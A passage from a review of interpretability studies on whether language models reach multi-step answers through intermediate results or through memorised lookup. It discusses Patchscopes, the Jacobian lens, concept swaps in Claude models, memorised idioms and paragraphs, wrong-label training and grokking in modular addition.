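| Two | 233 of 531 (44%) | 609 of 1,029 (59%) |
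| Three | 133 of 499 (27%) | 330 of 807 (41%) |
| Four | 42 of 220 (19%) | 275 of 672 (41%) |

If a model joined each pair of neighbouring facts with the same chance of success, Llama's rate on four-step questions would be about $0.59^3$, or 21%, because a two-step question needs one join and a four-step question needs three. The actual rate is nearly twice that, and GPT-J also exceeds its predicted rate. The models may be guessing some final answers without completing the chain. The longer questions may also have easier answers or involve better-known entities, since the model had to know every fact in them.

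Some failures seem to occur because the model finds an intermediate result too late to use it. If a model looks up capitals in layers 15 to 20 but doesn't identify the state until layer 22, no layer remains in which to look up that state's capital. Pan and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues (2024) corrected many such errors by *back-patching*, which takes a hidden state from a later layer and inserts it into an earlier one of the same run. A second pass through the same layers wouldn't obviously help a model retrieve a memorised answer directly, so this suggests that the models were attempting two steps. However, back-patching also gives the model extra layers of processing, which could help in other ways.

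### Answers that become readable before the steps

If a model works through a chain in order, Texas should become readable at an earlier layer than Austin. Liu and colleagues tested this on the MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. They applied a Patchscope to the last token of the subject's name and the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity in the chain appeared in the output. The table gives the averages.

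| Number of steps | Model | First intermediate result, read at the name | Final answer, read at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GPT-J 6B | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| Two | Llama 3 8B | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three | GPT-J 6B | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| Three | Llama 3 8B | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four | GPT-J 6B | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Four | Llama 3 8B | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In two-step questions, the intermediate result appears before the final answer, as expected. With four steps, Llama's final answer appeared before the first intermediate result. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. At the end of the question, the order was completely reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 4.24 on average and the third, second and first intermediate results at layers 6.08, 13.18 and 19.43.

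Their explanation is that a model recalls facts from the context as a whole as well as step by step. A question that asks for a continent, for example, may lead the model to retrieve "Europe" before it has identified the country. A few chance mentions in shallow layers would also lower an average. The four-step inversion in Llama remained after filtering, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

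The early answer may have little to do with how the model reaches its final one. This was tested by taking hidden states from a run with noise added to the subject's name and inserting them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the end of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject, especially in longer chains. In Llama, where the inversion was clearest, replacing early states at the end of the question had a much weaker effect than replacing those at the subject. Llama therefore seems to rely mainly on processing at the subject's name, even though the answer appears early elsewhere.

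The GPT-J result is evidence for a more direct route, because the early states at the end of the question differed between the two runs only because of the information they had received from the subject. It doesn't show that this information was the answer.

The experiment rules out using order of appearance as a simple test for reasoning. It doesn't settle whether the models also compute the chain, since a stray early copy of "Europe" can coexist with a slower calculation that produces the same word.

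### The Jacobian lens

Patchscopes can't easily separate what a state contains from what the verbalizer adds. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, avoids running a second prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It starts from a small change to a hidden state at layer $\ell$ and asks how the final hidden states change, both at the same token and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian, and the lens averages it over positions and about a thousand texts:

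$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by this matrix, then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The slopes have to be averaged over many texts. In the question about Dallas, strengthening the representation of Texas makes "Austin" more likely, so slopes from that prompt alone would link the representation to the final answer. Across many ordinary texts, strengthening it mostly makes the model more likely to say "Texas" at some point, so the average links it to the intermediate result instead.

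In one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens found "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the final output, gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. It's unclear whether the J-lens output is noisy in the first third of the model because those layers contain nothing it could name or because they encode that content in another form. Either way, the J-lens is of little help in studying how the model joins names.

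Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the hidden state at a given layer, and an experimenter can use these directions to exchange one concept for another. Let $V$ contain the directions for the original and replacement concepts, and let $c = V^{\dagger}h$ be the amounts of each in the hidden state. The swap is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it now contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside those two directions stays the same. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 6 instead of 8.

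Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The predicted new answer became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps answer one of the main objections to ordinary activation patching, which is that a hidden state taken from a question about ants' legs may already contain the number 6. They instead use a direction averaged over a thousand unrelated texts. That direction could still point slightly towards "6" if "ant" and "6" tend to appear together, so one test compared swapping the intermediate result with swapping the answer itself at various depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it carried the answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier.

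The timing also counts against a subtler explanation, that the model never identifies the state and instead adds a vague sense of "Texan" to a request for a capital. If so, Texas and Austin would be two expressions of the same information, and neither should become effective before the other.

A planned rhyme is an even clearer case, because the intermediate result affected a word that came before it. Claude was about to end a couplet with "the coming fight". When the experimenters replaced "fight" with "light" in its hidden states, it wrote "morning light". Nobody had inserted "morning", which suits the new ending, so the swap changed more than the rhyme word itself.

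### How little of a representation matters

They also built representations of intermediate results without the lens. For each result, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different questions about it. They then split the average into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as predicted, over 90 two-step questions.

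| Swapped between the two concepts | Predicted answer became the top choice |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words themselves | 60% |
| The part expressible in J-lens directions | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-lens part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of the representation therefore had little effect on the answer unless it first affected the J-lens part. Linear probes can be seriously misleading because they would read the intermediate result from the large remainder, which is mostly unused.

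### What happened to simple recall

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens part of a model's hidden states to a *global workspace*, a term from neuroscience for a limited store that many processes in the brain can read. They argue that models use it for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic tasks. If computing an answer required the workspace and looking one up did not, intervening on the workspace would be a practical way to tell them apart.

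Some of the evidence looks promising. At each token, the experimenters removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a range of layers, leaving in place those for any word the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped from almost perfect to almost zero. Scores stayed close to normal on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding answer phrases in a supplied text (SQuAD), and judging sentiment and grammar.

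But the same treatment badly damaged performance on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering answer choices. Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller, untreated Haiku 4.5. It also got worse at translation, summarising and writing sonnets. The distinction between recall and reasoning does not easily explain why the MMLU and TriviaQA results differed, because both tests rely heavily on stored knowledge. A more likely explanation is that the model can recognise the answer on MMLU but has to produce it on TriviaQA.

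Swaps also work on simple recall. In one experiment, the prompts named a subject such as France and asked for its capital, language or continent. Replacing "France" with "China" in the hidden states changed all three answers to the ones for China. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap.

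Each of these questions needs only one step. After the swap, the model can simply look up the entry for China, so an answer that changes with the swap isn't necessarily computed. To show computation, the swap has to replace an *intermediate* result, which the prompt doesn't name and the model has to find for itself, as with the spider. The experiment with France is still useful because it shows that the model uses one direction for several questions, as a two-step route requires.

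The maths results fit better with the idea that intermediate results matter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing the J-lens directions hurt performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Once the model has written a step down, it no longer has to hold that step in its hidden states.

Another of their experiments bears on whether retrieval switches sharply between entries. They blended the input vectors of two countries, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and placed the mixture in ordinary sentences. In early layers, the hidden state followed the proportions of the blend quite smoothly. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at some threshold. A table with separate entries should produce this abrupt change, but a network that computes a category could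 too. The gradual early response suggests that the first layers don't match country names against such a table, at least when the name is a single token and the model doesn't have to join several.

### Intermediate results with more than one token

The J-lens can only read out single tokens, so "black hole" shows up as "black" at best. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends it with Concept Lens. This method first takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, shows the model the source text, and has it complete each token into a possible concept. It then scores each candidate against the hidden state. To get a vector for "black hole", it puts the words into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember them, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The hidden states over that unrelated sentence should still carry some trace of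 the concept, and their weighted average, minus a baseline, is the concept's vector.

As a check, Gong, Huang and Wang split 500 single-token words in two, such as "air" and "port", and built a vector for each word from its pieces. The vector's closest match among the 500 original J-lens directions was the right word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the directions of the two pieces. This supports the finding that models turn familiar pieces into a representation of the whole word, though the method needed a prompt that explicitly presented the pieces as a concept.

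The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences that each hinted at an intermediate concept without naming it. One had to be completed with the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so a model should represent the concept of a black hole before answering "event horizon". In five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens ranked the intended concept among its top ten for 36.6% of sentences when built on the J-lens. It reached 54.5% when built on the R-lens, a variant designed for better readings in early layers. Template Lens, which chooses from a list of concepts prepared in advance, reached 21.7%.

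Template Lens was limited mainly by its list, which contained only 25.7% of the intended concepts. When the experimenters added the right concept to the candidates, Concept Lens's success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Finding candidates is therefore harder than scoring them. It also relies on the source text, which may reveal the concept whether or not the model represents it. The scoring reduces this problem, since swapping in the hidden state from another sentence, with the same candidates, shifted the ranking towards that sentence's concept.

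Failing to find an intermediate concept is ambiguous because the model may never have represented it. For example, the model could go directly from a phrase about trapping light to "event horizon" without representing "black hole". Gong, Huang and Wang acknowledge that their sentences imply an intermediate concept but don't guarantee that the model represents it.

The experiment swapped concepts between pairs of sentences containing the same kind of question. For swaps made with vectors built on the J-lens, the table gives the share of trials in which the other sentence's answer entered the model's top ten predictions and the original answer dropped out.

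| Model | Original concept removed, new one added | New concept added only | Random direction added only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 0.8% |

The comparison with random directions makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. Counting any place in the top ten as a success is a looser standard than requiring the top spot, as Gurnee and colleagues did, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

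The trials in which the experimenters only removed the original concept are the most informative about direct routes. The original answer stayed in the top ten in 30% to 43% of them. If the answer depended entirely on that concept, removing it cleanly should usually have eliminated the answer. Some of these answers may have come from a direct route, but the removal may also have been incomplete, or the model may already have used the concept in earlier layers.

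### Lookup and calculation in arithmetic

A model can store sums just as it stores capital cities, although arithmetic is often treated as the clearest case of reasoning. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, while a table for single digits needs only 100 and can be reused for every column. To add 36 and 59, a model could look up that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and carries one, then add the tens. It could also combine the last digit with a rough estimate of the total. Both methods use table entries, but the sum as a whole is computed because the last digit is an intermediate result that is also used in many other sums.

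Longer calculations have intermediate results that are easier to follow. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to find 21 and 42 on the way to 49. At first, all three numbers rose together in the J-lens rankings at the last token. Then 21 reached the top at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 in the final layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the result.

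This is strong evidence that Opus computed the whole expression in stages. It doesn't show how Opus got from 4 and 17 to 21, which could have been by a lookup, a calculation with digits or something else. Because the three numbers rose together, a moderately high rank is also poor evidence that a model has already worked out a particular number.

Swaps were much less successful with small numbers than with countries. In the one-step questions, the directions for number words were only weakly present, and replacing them seldom changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models may handle small numbers outside the workspace or represent them in directions that don't match the words. Patel and colleagues found that the automatic annotation method that had worked so well on capitals produced labels too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic.

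A model can also use a general rule that is wrong. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models often ignored order in operations, treating 9 − 4 and 4 − 9 as the same. This worked while the problems followed a fixed template, but accuracy collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the statements. Such a rule applies to numbers the model has never seen together, so it isn't a stored answer to one problem, but it isn't the calculation the question calls for either. Success on new numbers is therefore stronger evidence against a table of complete problems than it is for any particular procedure.

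### Why a readable result may go unused

In one of the Claude experiments, the model used the same concept for some tasks but not for others. It was given a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens found "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. The experimenters then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states of the question. After the swap, Claude answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were much the same across eight passages.

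The passage was unchanged, so Claude had plenty of other evidence that it was in Spanish, and it had the same evidence when it said French. The tasks must therefore differ in which information they draw on, and nobody could have predicted that from a readout of "Spanish".

The absence of an intermediate result from the J-lens readings doesn't show that an answer was memorised. When Claude had to continue a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the line at about the right place, although no character count appeared in the readings. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When Claude was asked how long the line was, a count did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Claude must have had some measure of length in both cases.

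Even when an intermediate result can be read from a model's activations, the model may not be using it to produce the current answer. It may have retrieved the result routinely, along with other facts about a familiar name, or it may need the result for a later sentence. It may also be using another copy of the same information.

A swap can change the answer only partly. If Llama has a direct association between Dallas and Austin as well as the route through Texas, replacing Texas with California should raise the score of Sacramento while leaving some support for Austin. Llama has no such association for a small Texan town that seldom appears in the same text as Austin, so the same swap should leave Austin with less support. Comparing the two results would give an estimate of how much the direct association contributes for Dallas, provided the swap removes Texas equally well in both questions.

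## Models and passages where the memorised items are known

Swapping the representation of Texas for that of California inside Llama or Claude is a strong test, but nobody can check whether its result is correct, because nobody knows what those models stored about Dallas during training. Some studies avoid this problem by choosing passages that a model could hardly produce without having memorised them. Others control the training data so that they can compare a method's result with the truth.

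### Idioms

A model that completes "crying over spilt" with "milk" has almost certainly stored the phrase, since water and wine also spill. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues used such phrases to study recall in GPT-2 and in BERT, another early transformer, in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022). They required that an idiom's last word be the only correct continuation in any context, and that it be predictable only from the whole phrase. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". GPT-2 Medium correctly completed 364 of the 814 idioms that passed their filters, and they counted those 364 as memorised.

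Haviv and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer. For memorised idioms, the right word rose to the top of the ranking in the lower layers while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability rose steeply to above 0.6. For idioms that the model got wrong and for snippets from Wikipedia, the probability ended at about 0.2 and there were no such clear stages. They conclude that models retrieve memorised text in early layers, although in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large the rise in rank lasted until layer 20.

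A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the memorised idioms are also the ones the model answered correctly and confidently. An easy sum might produce the same two stages, but the study did not include one as a control. The experimenters also disabled most of the feed-forward cells in up to three neighbouring layers. Doing this in the first layer changed every memorised completion, while doing it in the upper layers rarely changed any. But they ran this test only on memorised idioms, and damage to the first layer might ruin any prediction, memorised or not.

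Later work tests whether models can interpret idioms as well as complete them. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that in most of the six languages tested, large models interpreted idioms more accurately when they had memorised them. In Chinese, two models also did well on idioms they had not memorised, so a model can sometimes work out what a phrase means without having stored its wording.

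### Memorised paragraphs

A model is less likely to reproduce a longer passage by guessing. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of paragraphs from its training data. They counted a paragraph as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. By this test, 442 of 13,450 paragraphs were memorised, including newsletter sign-up forms and trademark notices.

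Changing one token in the prompt could disrupt the recitation. In one newsletter form, replacing "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt cut the number of correct tokens by 45. On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than others. These paragraphs were certainly in the training data, and the model mostly continued them despite the change, so sensitivity to a single token is a poor test for lookup, at least with long prompts.

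To find the weights involved in memorisation, Stoehr and colleagues measured how strongly the prediction error depended on each weight. For memorised paragraphs, the dependence was stronger in the lower layers. Retraining a random 0.1% of the weights did not work, but retraining the 0.1% on which the error depended most made the model forget more memorised text than retraining all the weights, and it disturbed other text less.

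One notable attention head, in layer 1, attended mostly to rare words. Its attention to a word had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the word was. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. However, they measured this preference over all their paragraphs, so the head does the same thing when there is nothing to recite. Activation patching also pointed to other components.

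### Passages added during training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) controlled what the model had seen. They took saved checkpoints of Pythia models and continued training two copies of each on the same data, except that one copy also received passages from 100 texts published after Pythia's training data was collected. Any difference between the copies should therefore come from those passages.

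Researchers first examined passages that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce although they seemed to be very rare in its training data. Over half followed templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt, and others were number sequences or slight variants of common texts. Reproducing a training passage therefore doesn't prove that a model stored it. After seeing a new passage once, in a batch of 128, the same model could continue it for only about 12 tokens at best, or five if the passage's tokens were shuffled.

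Intervention experiments show that even a memorised passage is only partly stored. Researchers replaced hidden states in the prompt with states from random text and checked which of the following tokens changed. If the prompt retrieved the whole passage as one entry, every token should depend on it, but many did not. Some depended instead on nearby grammar, as when a closing bracket depended on the opening one.

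Huang and colleagues then moved hidden states from the copy that had memorised the passages into the copy that had never seen them. At the last layer, this made the second copy produce the next memorised token 85% of the time, but no single transfer reliably produced four such tokens in a row. In another test, they transferred only the input to an attention or feed-forward layer and let the second copy's own weights process it. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked. Only about 30% still worked for a few components in layers 1, 3 and 4, so these components probably hold more of the information specific to the passages.

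They conclude that recitation relies heavily on general language ability rather than a dedicated store. The low figures in a few layers suggest that some of the information can still be located. More recently, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* that the components that start a recitation can also keep it going, but those that only keep it going cannot start it.

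Huang and colleagues also tested whether attempts to erase passages from GPT-Neo had worked. After the sparse retraining that Stoehr and colleagues used, the model still recited an average of 23 tokens when given the original prompt. With the most successful of about 1,000 altered prompts, it recited 36. Trying so many prompts explains part of the increase, but the test shows that an intervention can suppress recitation from one prompt without removing the passage from the model.

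### Where the findings disagree

The studies from 2022 to 2024 used small models, and later work only partly confirms where they located memorisation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorised passages through the training of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. At saved checkpoints, they simulated a training step and broke its effect on a passage into contributions from individual weights. Memorisation depended most on the lower layers. In those layers, other training data tended to overwrite frequently repeated passages, which may be why those passages needed repetition.

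The weights that change most during memorisation are not necessarily the ones responsible for recitation. The input vectors received some of the largest updates, but removing their highest-ranked weights damaged all predictions equally. When Eichin and colleagues excluded the input vectors, setting a tiny share of the other weights to zero stopped nearly all recitation in Pythia 1B, with little effect on control text. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single early attention head was enough to stop recitation.

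This result resembles the one from GPT-Neo, but a single head is unlikely to store dozens of unrelated passages. It more plausibly supplies information that the model needs to retrieve any of them. The experiment used only the original prompts, so the model might still produce the passages under the altered prompts that Huang and colleagues tried.

| Study | Models | What counts as memorised | Main location |
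|---|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | GPT-2, BERT | Correct last word of an idiom | Early layers |
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | 50 exact tokens after a 50-token prompt | Lower layers, one head in layer 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, mainly 160M | Longest exact continuation of an added passage | Spread out, more specific in layers 1, 3 and 4 |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 32 exact tokens after a 32-token prompt | Lower layers |
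| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 48 exact tokens after a 64-token prompt | Layers 23 to 25 of 32 gave the best edit |

The last row differs most from the others. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) discusses a similar conflict, in which another group reduced recitation by disabling attention in the highest layers. It argues that an attention layer's role depends on the form of memorisation, such as whether the model recalls a passage or guesses it. The interventions also differ. An early layer may recognise a passage while a late one helps write it out, in which case disabling either would stop the recitation.

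The label "memorised" is not fully reliable. Eichin and colleagues could not get Pythia to reproduce 10% to 20% of the passages on a published list of text it had memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

Placing information at a known location tests localisation methods more directly. Chang and colleagues did this in a 2024 benchmark, which *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises. The methods could identify neurons that contributed to memorisation, but disabling those neurons often affected other memorised sequences too.

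### Wrong answers that a model has to memorise

Passages have no correct answer that a model could work out instead of recalling, so they can't show how recall and reasoning compete. To study that competition, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on reasoning tasks in which 5% of the training answers were wrong. A model can fit those wrong answers only by memorising them.

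One task was adding two four-digit numbers. The wrong answers in the training data differed from the correct sum in every digit, so partial addition could not produce them. The other task was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data also stated the individual facts, for instance that Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen. Drew is the intermediate result and Helen is the correct answer. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the memorised wrong answers and also answered new questions correctly.

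The models learned the rule before they memorised the wrong labels. After 4,000 training steps, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong labels only after about 5,000 steps.

Even in the finished addition model, the logit lens at layer 2 still gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised one for about 10%. One layer later, at the output, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. The 50% may overstate how much of the sum the model had worked out, because adding the thousands digits and ignoring any carry gives the right first digit about half the time.

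Du and colleagues then extracted a *circuit* for each kind of answer, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that is enough to produce that answer. Testing every connection by activation patching would be slow, so they compared two runs with different questions and estimated each connection's effect from a slope, much as Han and colleagues did for neurons. They kept just enough of the most important connections to recover a chosen share of the score difference between the two runs, up to 99%. If the answer scores 10 in the normal run and 2 in the other, a 99% circuit must reach 9.92.

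The circuits for memorised answers contained most of the circuits for correct ones, which suggests that a memorised exception uses the general computation and adds something to it. For addition, however, the memorisation circuit included a very large share of all connections. A circuit with 90% of the connections would contain about 90% of a random circuit, so the overlap should be compared with what chance would produce. Two circuits can also use the same connection to carry different information.

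To address the second problem, Du and colleagues also removed the directions from which a linear probe could read the intermediate person, such as Drew. The model then became much less likely to give its memorised wrong answers, although the removal reduced correct answers to new questions more. The control was rather weak because it removed only one random direction. A probe for 20 people can use up to 20 directions, and the experimenters removed up to three such sets.

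The model can't retrieve a wrong answer from the intermediate person alone. The task has 8,000 questions but only 400 facts for the second step, so about 20 questions share each fact. To give a wrong answer to just one of those questions, the model must also retain something about Adam or the word "mentor".

Du and colleagues reject the idea of a lookup table because disabling important attention heads weakened memorised answers only moderately. This is good evidence against a table that requires an exact match. But the key-value memories in feed-forward layers also respond to partial matches, so they too would fail gradually. The result seems to lie between lookup and computation. The model stores the final answer, but retrieves it partly through intermediate results that other questions share.

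For addition, the experimenters could follow how memorisation changed single neurons. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. One neuron usually responded to totals in certain ranges, including 7,000 to 9,000. For this problem, its activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern stayed much the same. When the experimenters restored the feed-forward activity from before memorisation, most wrong answers became less likely and the model still solved new addition problems.

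This case shows that the methods described earlier can mislead. A probe finds the intermediate result and removing it does damage, even though the final answer is known to be memorised. Swapping the intermediate result should be a stricter test. If the model computes its answer, replacing Drew with another mentor should make it name the new mentor's crush. There is no reason to expect this if the model has stored a wrong answer.

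### Curvature and the weights behind single items

If exceptions add something to a general computation, it might be possible to remove the addition and keep the rest. The edit by Merullo and colleagues does this without a list of the items the model has memorised, and it impaired recall far more than logic. It uses *curvature*, a measure of how sharply the prediction error rises when a weight changes.

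The curvature is usually high for a single memorised item, because a small change to the right weights makes the model lose it. But different items depend on different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 2 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 2. Averaging over many texts therefore makes directions that serve single items look flat compared with directions that many texts share.

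Computing the curvature for every pair of weights in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it needs only two smaller matrices:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

The vector $a$ is the input to $W$, and $g$ shows how the error depends on its output. Let $u_i$ be the main directions of $G$, with strengths $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ those of $A$, with strengths $\mu_j$. The weight matrix is then a sum of components, each with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature, a set called $S$, until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the others to zero:

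$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The table compares this with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. Lower perplexity means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| OLMo 2 7B | Web passages recited exactly | Historical quotes recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
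| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet, trained on web passages, transferred poorly to quotes. The curvature edit affected both kinds of text, which supports the idea that memorised texts share something in the weights. The edit still relied on some labels, because the experimenters used known memorised passages to choose the layers. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

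An image classifier provides a cleaner check, because the experimenters had given 10% of its training images random labels. After the edit, the classifier gave the false label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It also became more accurate on new images. This fits the results on wrong sums well. The general computation was evidently still there, and removing the narrow additions let it determine the answer.

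The drop in OLMo's maths scores is harder to interpret. We know the model memorised the passages, but nobody knows whether it memorised its sums. Components that do exact calculation could also look flat, so sensitivity to the edit isn't enough to classify an answer as lookup.

### A table and an algorithm in one network

The best-understood example of both memorised lookup and computation is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did poorly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it abruptly learned to answer those too, a pattern known as *grokking*.

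After training, the network places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 450°, which is 90° past a full turn. This is the position of 3, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12.

The network does this with products of sines and cosines:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 8 and 7, with $w = 30°$, this gives $(-0.5)(-0.87) - (-0.87)(-0.5) = 0$. The matching formula for the sine gives 1, so the angle is 90°. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ with $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin.

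Adding a second frequency separates them. With $w = 150°$, the answer 3 again scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score −0.87. The total for 3 is now 2, the totals for 2 and 4 are 0, and no other answer totals more than 1. The network used five frequencies, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any of the five frequencies hurt performance, whereas removing all the others improved it.

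To follow the two routes during training, Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the output at earlier checkpoints and measured the error on the *training* pairs. During the first 1,400 passes, this error fell together with the ordinary training error, so the network was fitting the pairs without the algorithm. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it rose again, although the intact network still answered the training pairs correctly, because the network gradually relied more on the algorithm and less on memorisation. The network shed most of what it had memorised and succeeded on new pairs only after this period.

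They decoded only the algorithm. They inferred the table from what the network could still do without the five frequencies, and did not identify an entry for each pair. Still, the experiment shows that both routes can support the same correct answers for thousands of training steps, which a test that expects to find only one route would miss.

Training penalised large weights, and the algorithm needed less total weight than the memorised pairs, much as sharing an intermediate result saves storage. Barez and colleagues describe later work that used the same explanation to predict "ungrokking", in which a network returns to memorising if its training set becomes too small. Transformers can learn different algorithms for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites research showing that they learn one of two methods for modular addition, called "Clock" and "Pizza".

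### From known cases to pretrained models

The order in which the two routes develop differs between settings. The modular network memorised first, while the models with wrong labels learned the rule first. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorisation developed at about the same time as basic grammar. The modular network also saw each training pair thousands of times, which is very different from how a large model encounters most facts.

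Locations also transfer poorly. A single attention head was enough to stop recitation only in the smaller Pythia models. The evidence is slightly better for the two stages seen in addition problems, where the correct answer appears before the memorised one, because Du and colleagues also found them in a model with 500 million parameters. However, they trained that model from scratch on the same task, so it lacked the other knowledge a pretrained model has.

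Wrong labels are also a special kind of memorised item because they contradict a rule the model knows, so the model can reuse the general computation for that rule. The irregular plural of "child" is similar, but an athlete's sport usually isn't, since no rule connects most names with a sport. Finding that exceptions depend on general circuits therefore doesn't show that ordinary factual recall does.

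A method's failures on known cases are more informative than its successes. If a probe detects an intermediate result when a small model gives an answer it is known to have memorised, the same finding in Llama can't show that Llama computed its answer. A method that succeeds in a one-layer network, however, may fail in a model with many overlapping routes to an answer.

Patchscopes can't be validated on most of these networks, because a model that only adds numbers can't describe a hidden state in words. Testing it requires known items in a capable language model, as in PersonaQA. For example, researchers could teach Llama which US state each of several hundred invented towns is in, and give a false state capital for a few of those towns. Llama would have to work out the state capital for most towns and memorise it for the exceptions. A reliable method should separate the two groups even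 though the questions have the same wording.

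## Adding an explicit table of token sequences to a model

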